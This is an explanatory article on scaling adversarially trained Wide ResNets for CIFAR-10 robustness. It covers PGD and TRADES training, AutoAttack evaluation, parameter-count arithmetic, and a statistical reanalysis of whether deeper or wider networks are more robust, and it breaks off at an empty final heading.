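# Depth versus width when scaling up adversarial training on CIFAR-10

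## What do depth and width mean in a robust image classifier?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Larger neural networks do better at it than smaller ones, and a network can be made larger by increasing its depth or its width. Depth is the number of layers that process an image one after another, and width is the number of features that each layer computes in parallel. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) varied both and reported that a deeper network can be more robust than a shallower one with the same number of parameters. Their largest model, WRN-70-16, became the usual design at the top of the field's main public leaderboard. Whether their comparison favours depth for the right reasons depends partly on how such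 networks learn and how researchers attack them, and partly on simple arithmetic about the networks' shape.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one percentage point of test accuracy equals 100 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

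An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier now gets it wrong. Researchers set a limit on the size of the alteration. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit allows all 3,072 numbers that make up an image to change at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. They expect that no change of this size alters what the picture shows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker could also rotate a picture or shift its colours. The RobustBench leaderboard includes an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy), but 0% of them when they are attacked within this limit (its robust accuracy).

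The usual remedy is to train on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. $S$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$ to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimum, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

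Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random permitted change and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \ell$ gives the direction in which to move each of the 3,072 numbers to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every number moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then resets any change beyond the limit to the limit. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$. If the change to one colour value is $+7/255$ and the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to $+9/255$ and the projection returns it to $+8/255$. After the tenth step, the training procedure updates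 the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary one.

Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, so adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, and extra layers or channels add correspondingly more training time. They still seem to be necessary. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. They explain that a boundary that separates the classes with a margin around every image can be far more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves.

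Three refinements recur in the later experiments. The first changes the loss. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, scores the network on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when its prediction moves under attack:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

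Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small 18-layer network, robust accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Any comparison of two architectures therefore has to hold $\beta$ fixed, or at least report both accuracies.

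Weight averaging takes almost no extra computation. The training program keeps a running average of the weights $\theta$, updated as $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$ with $\tau$ just below 1, and researchers test the network with $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. In the DeepMind experiments, it raised robust accuracy by 1.41 percentage points when training used only CIFAR-10, and by 0.73 points when training also used 500,000 images from the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

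The remaining refinement is early stopping, which counters robust overfitting. Longer training rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can make adversarially trained networks less robust. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy on the test set shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as its loss on attacked training images kept dropping. TRADES declines in the same way, and Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network did not remove the problem. The standard remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the best version of the weights. Rice and colleagues also argued that early stopping alone lets plain adversarial training match TRADES. Gowal and colleagues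 stopped both early and still found TRADES about one point ahead, with and without the extra images. Weight averaging makes the exact stopping point less important, because it keeps robust accuracy at its peak for about 25 passes through the training data.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set. Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require determining whether any permitted change to each test image causes a misclassification, which is computationally intractable. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so published figures are upper bounds, and a network can look robust merely because the attack on it was poor.

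AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is the standard defence against this problem. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them, or can mistune them, for a particular network:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
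- the same procedure with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores, with no gradients at all.

The second loss replaces cross-entropy, which can make a network falsely appear robust when its output scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's predictions, but it can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. The second loss divides one gap between scores by another, so the constant cancels.

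AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models with deterministic predictions, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Adversarially trained networks held up much better than most alternatives, but the main TRADES network still fell from 56.43% under the most damaging attack reported in its paper to 53.08% under AutoAttack. Many of the differences between deep and wide networks are much smaller than three points, so robust accuracies measured with different attacks should not be compared.

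RobustBench publishes AutoAttack results on a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. The RobustBench maintainers accept only networks that always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients, and do not run an optimization procedure while classifying, because other networks can defeat standard attacks without being robust. The leaderboard also flags a network when Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

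RobustBench ranks models by their "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced. One entry has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack designed for it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The leader has 73.71% on both measures. For most Wide ResNet entries, the two figures are the same or differ by a few hundredths of a point. A separate column marks models that used extra real images, because these raise both clean and robust accuracy. Images from a generative model don't count as extra data in that column, but are mentioned in the notes beside each entry.

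### The shape of a Wide ResNet

Most of the networks on that leaderboard are Wide ResNets, a family introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). Their basic operation is the convolution, in which a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, slides across the image and produces a map of responses called a channel. In these networks, a wider layer has more channels, so it computes more features at every position.

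A residual network groups its convolutions into blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$, so information can also travel along the shortcut unchanged. In a Wide ResNet, each block has two 3×3 convolutions, and there are three stages of $n$ blocks. The first stage works at the full 32×32 resolution with $16k$ channels, the second at 16×16 with $32k$, and the third at 8×8 with $64k$. A 16-channel convolution precedes the three stages, and averaging and a classification layer follow them.

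In the name WRN-d-k, $d$ is the depth and $k$ is the widening factor. The network has three stages, each with $n$ blocks of two convolutions, which makes $6n$ convolutions. It also has an initial convolution and, at the start of each stage, a 1×1 convolution that adjusts the number of channels on the shortcut. The total is $d = 6n + 4$, so depths increase in steps of six, such as 28, 34, 40 and 46.

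A 3×3 convolution from $a$ channels to $b$ channels has $9ab$ weights. A block in the middle of the first stage has two convolutions from $16k$ to $16k$ channels, so it has $2 \times 9 \times (16k)^2 = 4{,}608k^2$ weights. The same calculation gives $18{,}432k^2$ in the second stage and $73{,}728k^2$ in the third. Adding one block to every stage therefore adds $96{,}768k^2$ weights.

The first block of each stage is different because fewer channels enter than leave. In the second stage it has

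$$9(16k)(32k) + 9(32k)^2 + (16k)(32k) = 14{,}336k^2$$

weights, where the last term is the 1×1 convolution on the shortcut. The corresponding figure in the third stage is $57{,}344k^2$. In the first stage only 16 channels enter, whatever the value of $k$, so only the second convolution contributes a $k^2$ term, $2{,}304k^2$. These three first blocks sum to $73{,}984k^2$, and the whole network has approximately

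$$P \approx k^2\big(73{,}984 + 96{,}768\,(n-1)\big)$$

parameters. The formula leaves out the initial and final layers, the normalization parameters and a few terms that grow only with $k$. Together they are negligible: for WRN-28-10 it gives 36.4 million, against the 36.5 million that Zagoruyko and Komodakis list. The table applies it to four networks that matter later, with the number of multiplications the convolutions need to classify one image.

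| Network | Blocks per stage, $n$ | Width, $k$ | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 10 | 36M | 5.2 billion |
| WRN-28-20 | 4 | 20 | 146M | 20.9 billion |
| WRN-46-15 | 7 | 15 | 147M | 21.3 billion |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 16 | 267M | 38.7 billion |

Width is squared in the formula because widening a layer increases both the channels it receives and the channels it produces. Doubling $k$ from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the size of the 28-layer network, from 36 to 146 million parameters. Depth enters the formula only through $n$. Doubling the number of blocks at $k = 10$ produces WRN-52-10, which has 75 million parameters, about twice as many as WRN-28-10. A network of width 10 would need about 94 layers to match the size of WRN-28-20.

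Computation scales in nearly the same way as the parameter count. A convolution applies each of its weights once at every output position, so the number of multiplications is the number of weights times the number of positions. There are 1,024 positions in the first stage, 256 in the second and 64 in the third. The weights per block quadruple from one stage to the next while the positions fall to a quarter, so an ordinary block needs about $4.7k^2$ million multiplications in any stage. The total therefore grows with $k^2$ and roughly linearly with $n$. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 are useful to compare because their parameter counts differ by about 1% and their computation by about 2%, so a difference in robustness between them cannot be explained simply by size or computation.

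Parameters and computation are spread differently over the network, however. When one block is added to each of the three stages, the third stage receives 76% of the new weights but only a third of the new computation, so a matched parameter count mostly reflects the size of the last, coarsest stage.

### Why ordinary training favoured width

When Zagoruyko and Komodakis designed these networks, the trend was toward very deep residual networks, some with more than a thousand layers and few channels in each. They suspected that many of the blocks in such networks contributed little. The shortcut lets the training signal bypass a block, so nothing forces every block to learn something useful.

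"Wide Residual Networks" found that wider, shallower networks did better on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and unaltered images. The thin ResNet-1001, with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters, had a test error of 4.92%, or 4.64% with a smaller training batch. WRN-40-4 reached 4.53% with 8.9 million parameters, and each training step took one eighth as long as ResNet-1001's. WRN-28-10 lowered the error to 4.00% and ran 1.6 times faster than ResNet-1001, despite having 3.6 times as many parameters. The wide networks are faster because a graphics processor can compute the channels of one layer simultaneously but must finish each layer before starting the next, so a thousand thin layers leave much of the processor idle.

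This was a strong case against a thousand layers and a much weaker one against forty or seventy. At fixed widths of 8 and 10, accuracy improved as depth rose from 16 to as many as 28 layers, and it dropped only at 40. Pairs of nearly equal size from the same set of experiments point both ways:

| Parameters | Deeper network | Test error | Wider network | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 17M | WRN-22-8 | 4.38% | WRN-16-10 | 4.56% |
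| about 36M | WRN-40-8 | 4.66% | WRN-28-10 | 4.17% |

The gap is 18 test images in the smaller pair and 49 in the larger, so neither is strong evidence. More width did not always help either, as WRN-28-12 had a higher error than WRN-28-10 (4.33% against 4.17%). The best network in these experiments was moderately deep and fairly wide.

Robustness researchers adopted that shape. Zhang and colleagues used WRN-34-10 for TRADES explicitly because Mądry and colleagues had used it, which made the two training methods comparable. By 2020 most work on CIFAR-10 robustness used WRN-34-10 or WRN-28-10, and the wider WRN-34-20 was also popular. The proportions came from experiments on clean accuracy, and researchers kept them so that results could be compared. According to Gowal and colleagues, nobody had yet run a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 that varied both the depth and the width of adversarially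 trained Wide ResNets.

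## What did the 2020 experiment on depth and width find?

Before 2020, some groups had made robust networks wider and others had made them deeper, each with its own training data and attacks.

### Earlier evidence that larger networks are more robust

Mądry and colleagues called capacity "crucial for robustness" after experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they started with a tiny network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 channels, and kept doubling the size of its layers. Very small networks could learn to classify unaltered images, but training against PGD left them predicting the same class for every image. Larger networks fitted the attacked images better. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wide network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack, and Mądry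 and colleagues expected larger networks to do better still. In both sets of experiments, they enlarged the networks only by widening the layers.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) noted that several papers had linked capacity to robustness but none had tested the link in isolation. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed the link. In its experiments, wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different optimization procedure. It suggested that larger networks have smaller gradients, which hinder some attacks without making the network more robust. A comparison of network sizes therefore needs attacks that still work when gradients are small.

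Rice and colleagues studied width more systematically, training 28-layer networks of many widths up to 20, the largest their hardware could run. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the best robust accuracy during training was 56.8% at width 10 and 58.2% at width 20. After robust overfitting, the wider network still led, 51.2% to 48.6%. It had four times as many parameters, so best accuracy rose by about 0.7 points per doubling of parameters.

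The main evidence for depth on CIFAR-10 came from Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, who added 200,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the training set. Their networks underfitted this much data, with low robust accuracy even on the training images, so they added layers while keeping the width at 8. Robust accuracy under MultiTargeted, a strong variant of PGD that aims at each wrong class in turn, was 53.35% for WRN-34-8, 55.04% for WRN-70-8 and 56.30% for WRN-106-8. By the formula in the previous section, these networks have about 30, 67 and 104 million parameters, so the gain was about 1.6 points per doubling of parameters. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that robustness was still rising at 638 layers.

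On these figures, adding a parameter through depth looks about twice as useful as adding one through width. But Rice and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, while Uesato and colleagues used extra images, and the two groups also used different training losses and attacks. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Twelve networks in two data settings

Gowal and colleagues removed these differences by training every combination of four depths (28, 34, 40 and 46) and three widths (10, 15 and 20). They trained the twelve networks on CIFAR-10 alone, then again with 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Those images have no reliable labels, so a separate classifier, trained without adversarial examples, labelled them.

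Within each data setting, the experiment varied only the shape of the network. It used plain adversarial training with ten-step PGD, without TRADES or weight averaging. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through training and again three-quarters of the way through. On CIFAR-10 alone, training lasted 200 passes through the data in batches of 128 images. With the extra images, each batch held 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from the extra set, and training lasted the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10.

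Adversarial training gives noisier results than ordinary training, so Gowal and colleagues ran each configuration twice. They used 1,024 held-out images, attacked with 40-step PGD, to stop each run early and to pick the better of the two. They then tested that run on all 10,000 test images.

The final test combined attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, using up to 200 steps and 10 random restarts. On two of other groups' published models, it gave robust accuracies 0.04 and 0.06 points below the AutoAttack leaderboard's figures, so the accuracies in the grid are close to what AutoAttack alone would give. The attacks are much stronger than the PGD tests in the earlier studies of width.

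The table gives the full results. Gowal and colleagues state parameter counts for only two of these networks, 36 million for WRN-28-10 and 186 million for WRN-34-20, so the counts here come from the formula in the previous section. The formula gives 184 million for WRN-34-20, but the difference is too small to matter.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
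|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36M | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-15 | 82M | 86.91% | 51.79% | 91.71% | 59.81% |
| WRN-28-20 | 146M | 86.87% | 51.78% | 91.63% | 59.90% |
| WRN-34-10 | 46M | 86.42% | 51.18% | 91.45% | 58.52% |
| WRN-34-15 | 104M | 86.40% | 51.12% | 91.84% | 59.61% |
| WRN-34-20 | 184M | 87.32% | 52.91% | 92.14% | 60.90% |
| WRN-40-10 | 56M | 86.27% | 51.89% | 91.47% | 59.47% |
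| WRN-40-15 | 126M | 86.94% | 52.18% | 91.66% | 60.44% |
| WRN-40-20 | 223M | 86.62% | 53.19% | 91.98% | 60.97% |
| WRN-46-10 | 65M | 85.98% | 52.02% | 91.71% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 147M | 86.73% | 52.74% | 91.78% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 262M | 87.22% | 53.24% | 92.08% | 61.14% |

Increasing network size clearly improves robust accuracy. The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 2.44 points higher on CIFAR-10 alone and 2.73 points higher with extra data. The extra images help much more, adding between 7.3 and 8.5 points for every network in the grid. The choice between depth and width therefore concerns a gain of two or three points.

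### The one closely matched pair

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are the only pair of networks in the grid with different shapes but nearly the same size. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, scores 0.96 points higher on CIFAR-10 alone (52.74% against 51.78%) and 0.66 points higher with extra data (60.56% against 59.90%).

The two networks had similar clean accuracy, with the deeper one 0.14 points lower in the first setting and 0.15 points higher in the second. Both took about five hours to train on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. The slowdown that Zagoruyko and Komodakis found with a thousand thin layers doesn't appear when 46 wide layers are compared with 28 wider ones.

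Whether chance could produce such leads depends on how much robust accuracy varies when the same network is trained again. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times in each setting and reported a spread of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.25 with extra data. If these are standard deviations and also hold for the larger networks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.33 and 0.35 points. The lead of 0.96 is then about three standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The lead of 0.66 is slightly less than two, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

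The second "if" is a serious one because WRN-28-10 is the smallest network in the grid, and we can't tell from its ten runs whether a network four times as large varies more or less. Gowal and colleagues obtained 52.91% with WRN-34-20 on CIFAR-10 alone, while a model that Rice and colleagues had trained with the same settings scored 53.38% in the same evaluation. That gap of 0.47 points is about half the larger lead and most of the smaller one. It may partly reflect differences in software, and two runs are too few to estimate a spread, but it gives no reason to think that large networks vary less.

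Keeping the better of two runs doesn't remove much of this noise. A difference of 0.25 points on 1,024 held-out images is only two or three images, so the choice between the runs is often nearly random. The ten-run spread also leaves out variation from the choice of test images, because every run was tested on the same 10,000. On a new sample of that size, a single network's robust accuracy would typically shift by about half a point. The accuracies of two networks would tend to shift together, though not exactly, because many of the same images are hard for both.

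Other pairs in the grid are less evenly matched but still informative. In the table below, a positive number means the deeper network did better.

| Deeper network | Wider network | Parameters of the wider network, relative to the deeper | Lead of the deeper, CIFAR-10 only | Lead of the deeper, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-28-20 | 1% fewer | +0.96 | +0.66 |
| WRN-40-15 | WRN-28-20 | 16% more | +0.40 | +0.54 |
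| WRN-46-10 | WRN-28-15 | 25% more | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-34-20 | 25% more | −0.17 | −0.34 |

WRN-40-15 beats WRN-28-20 in both settings despite being smaller, which seems to support depth further. But the deeper network wins in both settings in only two rows, and WRN-28-20 is the wider network in each of them. If it happened to train badly, both rows would favour depth by accident. In the last two rows, the wider network wins three of the four comparisons, but it also has a quarter more parameters.

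WRN-28-20 does seem to have fallen short. At depths 34, 40 and 46, widening the network from 15 to 20 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone by 1.79, 1.01 and 0.50 points. At depth 28 it made no difference (51.79% against 51.78%), and with extra data it added only 0.09 points. This may be bad luck in training, or 28 layers may be too few to make use of so much width, which would be a real advantage for depth. A few repeated runs of WRN-28-20 could have separated these explanations, but the paper reports none.

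### Averages over the whole grid

The grid contains every combination of four depths and three widths, so the average gain from each increase in depth or width can be calculated using all twelve networks. Gowal and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but it needs only the numbers in their table. Averaging robust accuracy over the three widths gives a mean for each depth, and averaging it over the four depths gives a mean for each width. The differences between neighbouring means are the average gains from each step.

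| Step | Parameters multiplied by | Gain, CIFAR-10 only | Gain, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 28 to 34 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Depth 34 to 40 | 1.21 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Depth 40 to 46 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Width 10 to 15 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Width 15 to 20 | 1.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Width gives the larger total gain, 1.31 points on CIFAR-10 alone against 1.21 for depth, and 1.78 against 0.99 with extra data. But the range of widths in the grid is also much more expensive. Going from width 10 to width 20 multiplies the parameters by 4, and going from depth 28 to depth 46 multiplies them by only 1.8. A fairer measure is the gain per doubling of the parameter count:

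$$\text{gain per doubling} = \frac{\text{gain in robust accuracy}}{\log_2(\text{factor by which parameters grow})}$$

The increase in depth amounts to $\log_2 1.80 = 0.85$ doublings, so the gain per doubling is $1.21/0.85 \approx 1.4$ points on CIFAR-10 alone and $0.99/0.85 \approx 1.2$ points with extra data. The increase in width amounts to $\log_2 4 = 2$ doublings, and the gains per doubling are about 0.65 and 0.9 points. Doubling depth therefore gains about twice as much as doubling width on CIFAR-10 alone and about a third more with extra data.

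This comparison could favor depth, which was tested over less than one doubling of the parameters, while width was tested over two. If each further doubling helps less than the one before, depth will look better per doubling. The step from width 15 to width 20 avoids this problem because it multiplies the parameters by 1.78, almost exactly as much as the whole range of depths. That step gained 0.82 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.62 with extra data, compared with 1.21 and 0.99 for depth. Depth still leads, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 alone is smaller than the per-doubling figures suggest.

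These averages also depend heavily on the networks at the edges of the grid. A least-squares fit weights all twelve networks equally and assumes a constant gain per doubling of depth and another per doubling of width. It gives similar results: 1.5 points for depth and 0.6 for width on CIFAR-10 alone, and 1.3 and 0.9 with extra data. The scatter of the networks around the fit also gives a rough estimate of noise that includes the large networks. This scatter is 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.26 with extra data. The scatter on CIFAR-10 alone is clearly larger than the spread over ten runs of WRN-28-10, either because larger networks vary more or because the gains are not constant.

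With that much scatter, depth's advantage per doubling is 0.9 points with a standard error of about 0.4 when training uses only CIFAR-10, and 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.3 when it also uses the extra images. The grid therefore provides moderate evidence for depth without the extra images and weak evidence with them.

Based on the trend fitted across all twelve networks, WRN-46-15 should beat WRN-28-20 by about 0.76 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.34 with extra data. The observed gaps were larger, at 0.96 and 0.66 points, almost entirely because WRN-28-20 falls below its fitted values, by 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively. WRN-46-15 is within 0.03 points of its fitted value in both settings. The matched pair that the paper singles out therefore favours depth more than the grid as a whole does, especially with extra data.

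Several individual results go against the averages. With extra data, WRN-28-15 beats WRN-46-10 (59.81% against 59.40%), although WRN-46-10, which is narrower and has a fifth fewer parameters, has 18 more layers. On CIFAR-10 alone, WRN-34-15 does not beat WRN-34-10 (51.12% against 51.18%), although it has more than twice as many parameters. WRN-34-15 also does worse than the shallower WRN-28-15 in both settings, by 0.67 and 0.20 points. Noise is a more natural explanation for this than harm from the six extra layers, since adding another six brings an improvement. If so, noise could also explain the matched pair's 0.66-point lead with extra data.

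The same caution applies to the apparent slowdown at the greatest depths. Going from depth 40 to 46 added only 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.07 with extra data, much less than the previous step. Extra depth could have stopped helping much at about 40 layers, but the slowdown could also be noise. Each mean rests on three networks, and if every network carries noise of about 0.25 points, the difference between the last two gains is less than two standard deviations in either setting. The narrower networks of Uesato and colleagues were still improving at 106 layers.

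### Training settings and the strength of the claim

Holding the training settings fixed makes the comparison controlled, but it can still favour one shape if different networks need different settings. For example, the best learning-rate schedule depends on the network. With extra data, WRN-28-10 scored 58.41% with the stepped schedule and 57.87% with a smooth cosine-shaped decay. When Gowal and colleagues moved to larger networks, they found that the cosine schedule was better, by 0.24 points for WRN-70-16 with weight averaging. The grid used the stepped schedule, which suited its smallest network.

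Other settings also change robust accuracy by about as much as the difference between the matched networks. For WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 added 0.88 points. With extra data, raising the extra images' share of each batch from 50% to 70% added 0.95 points, and using a newly selected set of 500,000 images added 0.71. A lead of 0.66 or 0.96 points under one set of choices could therefore shrink or grow if each network were tuned separately, though these findings don't show that the grid treated wide networks unfairly.

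Gowal and colleagues concluded cautiously that "for identical parameter count, deeper models can perform better". The matched pair supports that statement, since it provides one example in each data setting, and the one on CIFAR-10 alone is hard to attribute to chance. Showing that deeper networks generally do better at equal size would require several matched pairs at different sizes, with repeated runs of each. The experiment also doesn't show which ratio of depth to width is best, because the most robust network in both settings had the most layers and the most channels.

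The experiment could have compared a second pair of networks of nearly equal size. WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters, within 2% of the 262 million in WRN-46-20, and training it with the same plain method would have tested a much larger difference in depth. Gowal and colleagues instead reported its main results with a combination of improvements that also changed the loss, the activation function and the averaging of weights, so its scores cannot be compared with those in the grid.

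## How did WideResNet-70-16 become the standard top model?

Gowal and colleagues introduced WRN-70-16 together with several changes to training, and the records it set in October 2020 reflect all of them. Using only CIFAR-10 data, they reached 57.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 53.74%. With 500,000 extra images, they reached 65.88%, up from 59.53%. Most of the first gain and about half of the second came from better training.

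### The combined training recipe

The final recipe used TRADES and weight averaging. The averaging factor was $\tau = 0.995$ per 1,024 training images, so the average mostly covered the last $1/(1-\tau) = 200$ updates at that batch size, or about four passes through CIFAR-10. With batches of 512 images, the factor became $\sqrt{0.995} \approx 0.9975$ per update, because it took two updates to cover 1,024 images.

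Gowal and colleagues also changed the activation function, which the network applies to values between convolutions. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. They used SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is smooth around zero and lets small negative values through. Smoothness alone doesn't explain why SiLU helped, because two other smooth functions, softplus and ELU, did worse than ReLU in the same test.

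The remaining changes depended on whether training used extra images. On CIFAR-10 alone, the batch size rose from 128 to 512 and the learning rate kept its stepped schedule. With extra images, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, the extra images made up 70% of each batch instead of 50%, and a newly selected set of 500,000 images replaced the old one.

Gowal and colleagues had measured most of these changes one at a time, on WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training. The table gives the gains in robust accuracy in percentage points. The SiLU figure for CIFAR-10 alone comes from the paper's detailed results; the main text gives 0.8.

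| Change | CIFAR-10 only | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Batches of 512 images | 0.88 | – |
| 70% extra images in each batch | – | 0.95 |
| New selection of extra images | – | 0.71 |
| Sum | 4.00 | 4.56 |

Together, the changes gained nearly as much as this sum. On CIFAR-10 alone, the full recipe raised WRN-34-20 from 52.91% in the grid to 56.82%, a gain of 3.91 points. With extra data, it raised WRN-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%, a gain of 4.35 points. For comparison, the largest network in the grid beat the smallest by 2.44 and 2.73 points in the same two settings.

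A large network did not make up for a poor choice of loss. Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-70-16 on the extra data with MART, a loss that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Its accuracy was 71.08% under a weak 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks, five points below the WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES and slightly below the plainly trained WRN-34-20 in the grid.

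### How much came from the network

The earlier record without extra data belonged to a WRN-34-20, and the one with extra data to a WRN-28-10. Gowal and colleagues trained both networks with their new recipe, so we can separate the recipe's effect from that of the larger network. Without extra data, the recipe raised the score of WRN-34-20 from 53.74% to 56.86%, and switching to WRN-70-16 added another 0.34 points. With extra data, the recipe raised the score of WRN-28-10 from 59.53% to 62.80%, and switching to WRN-70-16 added another 3.08 points. The switch added much more with extra data largely because WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10, but only about 1.4 times as many as WRN-34-20.

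In a follow-up by the same group, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared WRN-70-16 with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone. They kept TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU but trained for longer, with 400 passes through the data. Their WRN-28-10 reached 54.44%, compared with 50.80% for the plainly trained one in 2020, and their WRN-70-16 reached 57.17%. Better training therefore added 3.64 points, and the larger network added another 2.73.

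They then changed how they prepared the training images. The usual method pads each picture by four pixels on every side and crops it back to 32 by 32 at a random position. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one training image with a piece of another. It raised WRN-28-10 to 57.50%, slightly above the result for WRN-70-16 with ordinary cropping, even though WRN-70-16 has seven times as many parameters. CutMix also raised WRN-70-16 to 60.07%.

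Earlier attempts to use data augmentation techniques such as CutMix in adversarial training had failed. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain that CutMix helps mainly when combined with weight averaging. CutMix prevents robust overfitting, so the average combines versions of the network that are about equally robust. These versions also make different mistakes. When the researchers compared three snapshots from one training run on the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made, on average, 888 errors that neither of the others made.

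The gain from a larger network can depend on the training recipe. With the 500,000 extra real images, CutMix lowered WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%, so the larger network's lead was 2.83 points with ordinary cropping and 4.50 with CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to use so much additional variety.

### WRN-70-16 against WRN-34-20

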